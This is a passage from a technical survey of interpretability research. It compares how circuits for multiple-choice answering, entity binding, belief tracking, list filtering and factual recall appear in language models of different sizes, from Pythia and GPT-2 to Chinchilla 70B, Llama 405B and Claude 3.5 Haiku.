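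Within the Pythia family, circuits often gain components as models grow, but more slowly than the models do. For someone who has to examine every component by hand, this means more work in a larger model, even though the circuit is a smaller share of it. The choice of unit can affect circuit size more than model size does. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of learned features were about a tenth the size of circuits made of neurons.

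### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the matched models that Venkatesh says are needed, at several sizes and with several random seeds. All the models should see the same prompts and start with a similar logit difference. Each ablation should remove the same unit in every model, either one query head or one whole group. Researchers should also ablate random heads from the same layers as a control and check how the ablations affect performance on ordinary text. Because of self-repair, they should also compare the models after removing equal amounts of direct contribution, as Gupta and colleagues did, and ablate suspected backups together with the heads they replace. Otherwise a model with good backups will seem to have a widely distributed circuit, even if only two heads normally perform the task.

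## Multiple-choice answering, from a 70-billion-parameter model to smaller ones

Researchers traced most of the circuits discussed so far in small models and then looked for them in larger ones, but they studied multiple-choice answering in the opposite order. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first circuit study of a model with 70 billion parameters, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. Others have since looked for the same mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions in smaller open models.

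### Why multiple choice

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right answer and then output its letter. Lieberum and colleagues tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They graded each model once on its most probable letter and once on its most probable answer text.

| Chinchilla model | Graded by letter | Graded by text |
|---|---|---|
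| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing scores 25%, so the 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter. The team confirmed this with questions that require no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word. The two smaller models put their probability on the four letters but spread it evenly, and only the largest model did better than chance.

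The task suited a test of whether circuit analysis works on large models because it is simple and well defined, like the name task, but the smaller Chinchilla models can't do it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard for a small network. They studied only how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, not how it knows which answer is correct.

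### From the answer's text to its letter

Suppose the prompt asks which gas plants absorb, lists the options (A) oxygen, (B) helium, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) neon, and ends with "Answer: (". Each letter comes before its text, so the residual stream at "C" can't contain the information that carbon dioxide is right. The model has to find the right text first and then the letter that labels it.

| Component | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
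|---|---|---|---|
| Early and middle MLP layers | Each letter | | Strengthen the letter's identity, so that later heads can copy it |
| Content gatherers | Final "(" | The end of "carbon dioxide" | Bring information about the right option to the end of the prompt |
| Correct-letter heads | Final "(" | "C" | Copy the letter, raising its logit |
| Amplification heads | Final "(" | The last few tokens | Probably strengthen the answer already in the stream |

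The team started from the output and calculated each component's direct effect on the right letter, compared with its effect on all four:

net effect = contribution to the right letter's logit − average contribution to the four letters' logits

For example, a head that adds 1.0 to "C" and 0.2 to each of the other letters has a net effect of 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, only 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supply 80% of the total positive net effect. When the researchers patched in the activity of all 45 components from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

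Patching revealed the content gatherers. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect, but patching it changed the answer a lot. Path patching showed that its output changes the queries of the correct-letter heads, and these queries determine the letter those heads attend to. Two other heads behave similarly. All three attend to the last tokens of the right answer's text, and sometimes split their attention between two options.

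This resembles the layout that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, where heads of the same name direct mover heads towards the right colour. Nobody has compared the two circuits directly, but the 70-billion-parameter model seems to combine known motifs in a similar way to do a task that smaller models in its family can't.

Other parts of the circuit are less general. Some of the 32 heads attend to all four letters about equally, and others attend mostly to the same letter whatever the answer is. Most of the 13 MLP layers help with only one or two of the letters. So the model's accuracy comes partly from components that could not do the task for every letter on their own.

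### Where the explanation fails

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what information the correct-letter heads use. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts (q̄ and k̄) and the difference from that average (Δq and Δk). The match between query and key then has four parts:

query · key = q̄ · k̄ + Δq · k̄ + q̄ · Δk + Δq · Δk

Only the last part identified the right letter. The researchers compressed Δq and Δk from 128 dimensions to three, and the heads worked as well as before on ordinary MMLU questions, so the heads need only these three dimensions to tell the letters apart. In them, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the cluster for the correct letter. The number three is expected, because four points with their average removed always fit into three dimensions.

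The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so the query in the example would mean "third item". To test this, they changed the format of the questions. Removing the introduction or replacing line breaks with semicolons made no significant difference. But when they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were weaker. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads paid almost no attention to the numbers.

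The heads therefore seem to combine "third item" with "labelled C". A reply under Nanda's online summary of the study suggests why. If the second option in the training text is always labelled B, training does not push the model to separate the two properties.

### Methods and understanding

The study tested the methods more successfully than it explained the model. Nanda, a co-author, wrote that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, although the engineering was painful and the analysis took many months of manual work. Direct effects, attention patterns and patching still isolated a small set of components, under 1% of the total.

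However, Lieberum and colleagues point out that restoring activity, as they did, finds a set of components that the answer passes through, but not everything that produced it. They also couldn't explain some of their results. The two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched, and on questions where B was the correct answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative effect when patched alone. The team suspected that backup components were distorting these measurements.

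The researchers summarised the correct-letter heads in a few lines of pseudocode, which finds the number of the right item, looks up its position and copies the token there. They called the pseudocode correct only to a first approximation. It wouldn't reliably predict what the heads do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They also didn't test the heads on ordinary text, which later work examined in Claude.

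Nanda guessed that features are about equally messy in models of all sizes, and became slightly more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments are much faster. The Chinchilla study couldn't test that guess, because the smaller models in the family don't do the task.

### Heads that choose an option in open models

The content gatherers have clear counterparts in other models. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) examined 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All had middle-layer heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the line break after the right option. When they ablated every head in Llama 3.1 8B whose preferred option was right more often than chance, accuracy fell nearly to the level of random guessing. It fell much less when they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads.

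A single attention head often indicated the right answer more accurately than the model's output did. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right letter 39.2% of the time, while the option that best matched the query of one middle-layer head was right 64.0% of the time. The model can evidently pick the right option internally and still output the wrong letter.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found similar heads while studying why models abandon correct answers. The researchers gave four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a passage arguing for a wrong option, then patched in each component's activity from a run without the passage. One or two heads per model accounted for most of the passage's effect. These heads attend to the line break after an option and copy a signal that identifies that option, so a persuasive passage can change the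 answer by changing where they attend.

Sun and colleagues consider these heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads, because they attend to the end of an option's text rather than its letter. Their output also forms a tetrahedron, but this tetrahedron represents what the head copies, while the one in Chinchilla represents how the head finds the letter.

The heads also affect answers outside persuasion. Another test used two versions of a prompt, one with the evidence needed to choose an answer and one without it. Patching one head's output from the version with the evidence into the version without it produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 47.4% in Gemma 3 12B. In Qwen3 4B, patching the strongest head did so in only 6.0% of cases, so the models differ in how much they depend on a single head.

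### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced how the answer forms across the layers of Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They patched the residual stream at the end of the prompt between versions of a question that put the right answer in different places. In Olmo, the decisive change came at layer 24 of 32 and depended on a single attention head. A few heads in later layers then raised the right letter's logit. MLP layers raised the logits of all four letters together, unlike the letter-specific MLP layers in Chinchilla. The important layers were the same for three sets of questions but differed between models.

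When the labels were random letters, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right labels only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 in Olmo may represent the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, these models would handle unusual labels in a separate late step. That might also explain why Chinchilla's correct-letter heads account for only part of its behaviour with random letters.

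Patching experiments support the separation between position and label signals. *MIB* used pairs of prompts that differed in both the position of the right answer and the labels. For example, the first prompt might label its options A to D, while the second labels them Q, Z, R and X and has the third option as the right answer. Copying a position signal from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "C", while copying a label signal should make it answer "R". On school science questions, the best position signals produced the expected answer 88% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Label signals produced the expected answer more often.

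Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the model's choice from the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The classifiers could predict which option the model would choose from the middle layers right after the last option, before the word "Answer". The letter became readable only in late layers near the end of the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in order, the early signal still matched the position of the right text, while the late signal matched its new letter.

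Patching the early signal for the chosen option barely affected the answer, which suggests that the model makes little use of this signal even though it is readable. Patching the signal at the final "(" changed the answer completely. But Wong and colleagues also found a signal after each option that indicates whether that option is right. In Llama, moving the signal for a right option to a wrong one shifted the logit for the wrong option's letter 75% to 87% of the way to its value when that option was right. In Qwen, the shift was 38% to 45%.

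Later heads therefore probably read these separate signals rather than a single decision stored after the last option. This fits the other studies, in which the choosing heads attend to the end of the correct option wherever it is in the list. Models may use similar position codes to track which attribute belongs to which person or object.

Models also differ in how much they separate position from label. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activity at the letters mostly followed the order of the list. In Qwen3 8B, it also depended on the letters themselves, as in Chinchilla.

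### How large a model has to be

The table combines results from Lieberum and colleagues, *MIB*, and Tulchinskii and colleagues. In the first test, the prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to give the matching letter.

| Model | Parameters | Answer in the prompt | MMLU, graded by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 6% | |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 100% | |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | | 59.5% |
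| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 100% | |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | Chance | 26% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 92% | 60.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Well above chance | 68% |

The studies used different prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little. GPT-2 small can score below 25% because its answer could be any token. But a model with half a billion parameters can answer multiple-choice questions, which the seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could not do.

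Training explains this better than size does. Wiegreffe and colleagues took versions of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training and tested them on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance after 80,000 steps to near 100% after 100,000, less than a sixth of the way through training, while the number of parameters stayed the same. This supports the suspicion that Chinchilla 7B had seen too few multiple-choice questions.

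The ability therefore doesn't need 70 billion parameters, but it is less certain that small models use the whole Chinchilla mechanism. Heads that choose an option by attending to its text are well established in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. There is less evidence for correct-letter heads outside Chinchilla. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that four heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, attend strongly to one option's label, and that how strongly they do so depends on the set of labels. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, attention to the letters was almost useless for identifying the answer when the prompt had no examples, but worked well for certain heads when it had five.

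The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so researchers could use path patching at each size to test directly whether the heads that choose an option also point later heads to its letter.

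## Binding and belief tracking in models of tens of billions of parameters

Binding means representing which attributes in a text belong to which people or objects. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, a model has to keep track of which letter belongs to which option. Much of the research on binding started with models of 30 billion parameters or more, so there is often no small-model circuit to compare the results with.

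### Two people and two cities

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Thailand with Bob. The model could keep the pairs apart by copying each name to its country, so that the residual stream at "Thailand" also carries "Bob". It could instead give both members of a pair the same abstract marker. "Alice" and "France" would carry a marker for pair 1, and "Bob" and "Thailand" would carry one for pair 2. To answer, the model would find the country whose marker matches Bob's.

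Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such markers, which they call binding IDs, in the Pythia and LLaMA families. They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA 30B and some on the 13- and 65-billion-parameter versions. Their hypothesis is that the activity at a country is a simple sum:

activity(country, pair) = vector for the country + marker for the pair

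The activity at a person's name has the same form. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two markers by subtracting the average activity at the first country from the average at the second. They averaged over 500 prompts so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the markers and make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the people's markers should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original pairs. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B's answers matched the original pairs.

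| Markers swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher. The swaps also worked in LLaMA 65B on a harder question, where the model had to work out a person's city and then look up which colour the resident of that city likes.

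The markers don't depend on the words' exact locations. When Feng and Steinhardt edited the position information so that the two names traded places, the answers barely changed. Markers from one task also work in another. In prompts with three pairs, removing the markers reduced accuracy to about chance. Adding markers estimated from prompts about people's favourite foods raised it to 80%, compared with 88% for markers from the original task.

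The swaps became more effective as models grew, which Feng and Steinhardt take as a sign that larger models can be easier to interpret. Part of the trend may reflect accuracy, since a model that often answers wrongly gives fewer correct answers for a swap to change. Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in multiple-choice questions, where a 13-billion-parameter model tied each letter directly to its option.

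### Looking back for what a character believes

Feng and Steinhardt studied where a model stores the markers, but not how it creates or retrieves them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues followed similar markers through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story they gave the model, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it filled.

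Researchers found a recurring pattern called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a marker. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits where the model needs that information. An attention head there matches the pointer with the address and brings the information forward. An induction head needs only one copy, because the repeated token itself supplies the query.

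The markers record order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second drink". When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model uses one lookback to find the right drink's marker and a second to turn that marker into a word.

| Layers, out of 80 | Position | What the residual stream carries |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" | Markers for the first character and first object |
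| 33–38 | "beer" | Copies of both markers, plus the marker for the first drink |
| By 34 | End of the prompt | Copies of both markers, taken from the question |
| 34–52 | End of the prompt | The marker for the first drink |
| After 56 | End of the prompt | "beer" |

The clearest test used a question about the contents of Carla's cup. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. In a paired prompt, Carla came first and her cup contained tea. Patching the residual stream at the end of the prompt from the paired run into the original run after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. This is the expected result if those layers carry a marker for the first drink rather than the finished answer, "tea".

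The account also correctly predicted when a patch would fail to change the answer. Changing the markers at the characters and objects changes both the pointer and the address, so the two should still match and the answer should stay the same, as it mostly did. When the team held the activity at the drinks fixed so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model must connect Bob with what Carla did. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the later text changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both changed it, as expected if one copy of a marker must match another. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the observed character's marker, but they can't confirm that with two-character stories.

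They repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found the same pattern. Because of the computation required, they patched only whole residual streams in these two models. In Llama-3-70B they had also isolated the directions that carry each marker, but these were specific to the simple stories. On BigToM, an existing benchmark with more natural stories, the same model seemed to use the same steps at similar layers but stored the information in different directions.

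Many smaller models can't do the task reliably, but size is only part of the reason.

| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy, no statement about who can see | Accuracy, with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 97% |

Without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 14B scored only 43% on the stories that included a statement about who can see. As with multiple-choice questions, training can matter more than the number of parameters.

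### Longer lists need more than order

A marker for "first" or "second" is enough in a story with two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts so that three possible mechanisms would give different answers after a patch. In one pair, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The other prompt lists Ann second, says that she loves pie, and asks about her. They then patched the stream from the end of the other prompt into the run on the original one.

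| What the patched stream carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The place in the list ("second") | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself ("pie") | pie |

When the list had 20 groups, position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others were items near the right position, as if the position marker had become less precise, and the model relied more on the name and the direct pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a similar mixture across the three families. A model of the process that combined all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

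The order-based account is therefore incomplete even for a single model. A study limited to two or three pairs would find a clean mechanism but overestimate how much of the model's behaviour on longer lists that mechanism explains.

### Heads that filter a list

The belief study located information by position and layer, whereas *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) identified individual attention heads. The work was mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with further tests on Gemma 2 27B. When the prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asks for the fruit, these heads attend from the end of the prompt to "Peach". Their queries encode the condition, "is a fruit", and the keys at each item encode what the item is.

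To show this, the team saved the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. Patching 79 heads, under 2% of the total, made the model favour the fruit in the new list in 86% of cases. Patching still worked in 80% of cases when the first prompt's list contained no fruit, so the queries don't just carry a particular answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model look for either one, with 65% success.

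The same heads handled other conditions with varying success. Patching succeeded in 84% of cases for people's professions, 58% for the country of a landmark and 50% for nationality, but only 4% for rhymes, which suggests that the heads filter by meaning rather than sound.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then searched for filter heads on each of six tasks. They ablated these heads by preventing the last token from attending to the rest of the prompt through them. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

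| Task | Filter heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Heads found on one of the four selection tasks mostly worked on the other three but not on counting, so they aren't a universal mechanism for processing lists. Moving a condition between tasks was harder when the model had to choose the first or last match, possibly because the queries then mixed the condition with the task.

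They also depend on the order of the prompt. If the question comes before the list, patching the queries has almost no effect, because the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item. When the team replaced the activity at every item with activity from neutral text, accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. The intact model scores 99.3% either way, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has switched methods.

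Other known types of head don't carry the condition. Patching the queries of 79 function vector heads or token induction heads almost never produced the expected item, and patching those of concept induction heads produced it in 8% of cases. This supports treating filter heads as a separate motif, although the team selected them by this same effect, which biases the comparison in their favour. Llama 3.1 8B does the basic selection task nearly as well as the 70B model, so the task doesn't require a very large model.

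### When the contents change

In all these tasks, the pairs stay fixed once the model has read them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when the pairs change. They told the model that a rabbit is in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then that the contents of R and S are swapped, and asked what Box R contains. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could leave the record unchanged and change where it looks when it reads the question.

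The results favour redirection. Information about the sock travelled from the sock's first mention directly to the end of the prompt. Patching the end of the sentence about the swap mainly affected the box in the question, while patching the end of the prompt had a stronger effect for every box.

Oh and Demberg studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used path patching to find the attention heads involved in the task, then ablated the other heads. Guessing at random among the three objects would score 33%.

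| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

A small circuit recovers much of the behaviour in every model. The roles of the heads are weaker evidence that the models share an algorithm, because the search was for five groups of heads based on an earlier circuit, and one group was empty after pruning in Gemma 2 9B.

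The models differed more clearly in how the heads that redirect the lookup find their target. If these heads match a marker in the query with one in the keys, changing the marker on either side should move their attention to the other object, and changing both should have no net effect. The table shows how far attention moved towards the other marker, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no change.

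| Marker changed in | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Neither (random direction) | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Only Gemma 2 9B clearly fits the prediction. In the Llama models, changing the keys moved attention, but changing the query did not, and changing both failed to cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg describe this as a difference between the Llama and Gemma families, but the effects in Gemma 3 12B are very small, so the split is less clear. The test assumes that each marker is a fixed direction that averaging can recover, so the Llama heads may still match markers that their queries encode in some other way.

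### Choosing the next step in a deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looked for heads involved in longer reasoning. They gave five models a set of facts and rules, with worked examples, and examined three decisions in each step: which fact to use, whether to stop adding facts and which rule to apply. The largest model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about three billion of them active.

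For each decision, patching about 3% of the heads from a clean run into a corrupted one restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and 60% to 85% for stopping. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and patching most groups of them had much smaller effects. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many of these heads carry the same information and can substitute for one another. If so, a search for the strongest heads would find where the model makes a decision but miss much of how the relevant facts reach that point.

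Ablating the top heads for all three decisions almost eliminated reasoning on the team's own problems. On two existing logic benchmarks, phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell to 35% and 41%, close to chance, though it still wrote its steps in the right format. MMLU scores also fell, though less, so these heads aren't only for deduction. The team used zero ablation, which may have caused some of the general damage.

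### How this differs from tracing a full circuit

Wang and colleagues did not decide in advance which roles the name circuit would contain. Prakash and colleagues, like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, began with a proposed algorithm, written as a small program with variables such as "marker of the correct drink". They then looked for a position and layer where patching the model had the same effect as changing that variable in the program:

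intervention accuracy = pairs where the patched model gives the predicted answer / all pairs

This approach works in a model with 405 billion parameters because it doesn't require testing every head or connection. It can give strong evidence, as the "beer" result did, but a high score shows only that the information is present and that later layers use it. The belief study doesn't establish which heads and MLP layers create the markers, or how many heads perform each lookback. In Llama-3-70B, the team linked individual heads to the markers by comparing the heads' weights with the relevant directions, not by ablating the heads.

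The studies that do identify heads leave other gaps. Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine MLP layers, and the connections they report between heads may run through other components. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain how a head selects an item but not how earlier layers supply the item's meaning. Only Oh and Demberg ablated all the heads outside a proposed circuit, and they left the MLP layers in place.

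The results therefore support the view that models from 14 to 405 billion parameters share an algorithm based on markers and lookups, but they can't show whether the models implement it with the same types of attention head. The position signal in GPT-2 small's name circuit may be a simple kind of order marker, which would link these results to a much smaller model.

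## Circuits traced through learned features in production models

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to examine addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs describe a computation in terms of learned features rather than heads or neurons. Unlike the method in the belief-tracking study, they don't require researchers to propose an algorithm to test.

### Why researchers turned to features

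Whole attention heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, and many single neurons also respond to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation for the neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them.

Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to rewrite a model's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, one kind of auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, was extracting features from models with billions of parameters. But a sparse autoencoder describes activity at only one point in a model, and to trace a circuit, researchers also need to know how earlier features produce later ones.

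### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to copy what the MLP layers compute. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, then

a(k) = threshold(W(encoder, k) × stream at layer k)

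copied MLP output at layer m = sum over k from 1 to m of W(decoder, k to m) × a(k)

Training reduces the copying error while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at each token. The team also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model.

Simply replacing the MLP layers with the copy loses too much accuracy. In the 18-layer model, the best copy gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The team therefore builds a corrected substitute for each prompt:

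1. They run the original model and hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the copy. The substitute now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the source's activation times a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature (invented numbers), it contributes 2.
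4. They prune the resulting graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match doesn't show that the substitute works the way the model does. The graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model.

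### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as a phrase or worked out by first identifying the state as Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both raise the score of "Austin". The team tested this by suppressing or replacing groups of features.

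| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing, because the California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain Haiku's answer of "Sacramento". The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method fixes the activity before a chosen layer in a way that makes some of them agree with the graph automatically. The team also pushed features to negative values instead of switching them off, so the changes were larger than any in normal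 operation.

The graph has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the two-step route, so Haiku seems to combine reasoning with a shortcut.

A simpler prompt allows a closer comparison with earlier work on factual recall. When the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Haiku. Together, the two paths form the additive pattern that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described.

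### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

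Some failures come from the error terms, which have no readable meaning and no inputs to trace. When the team gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't tell why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although suppressing a feature can affect the model's output.

The transcoder can also simplify a computation too much. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate features at each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into its first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but it hides a stage that the original model may have, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The number of steps in a graph is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of steps in the model.

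Ameisen and colleagues tested more generally how well the graphs matched the models by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. The predicted effects of a change were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate after many layers.

The most serious gap is that the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows only that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the matching step that defines an induction head. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the letter B came from the option labelled B but not how the model selected that option. The first version of the method therefore couldn't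 test for some of the best-known mechanisms from earlier circuit research.

### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. If a head's query and key are both sums of features, the attention score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

attention score = sum over pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × match between them) + bias and error terms

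The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. For this they used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, because the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found both steps of induction. A small group of heads carries "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it activates a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and copy the name. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

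The heads use more information than the two-step account requires. First-step heads respond to a first name that follows a title, and second-step heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, "Mary" features in the query also match features in the key for the token after "Mary". This more literal match occurs alongside a separate one between features for aunts' and uncles' names.

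Kamath and colleagues' intervention also suggests self-repair. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads compensate for the change, as in the Hydra effect.

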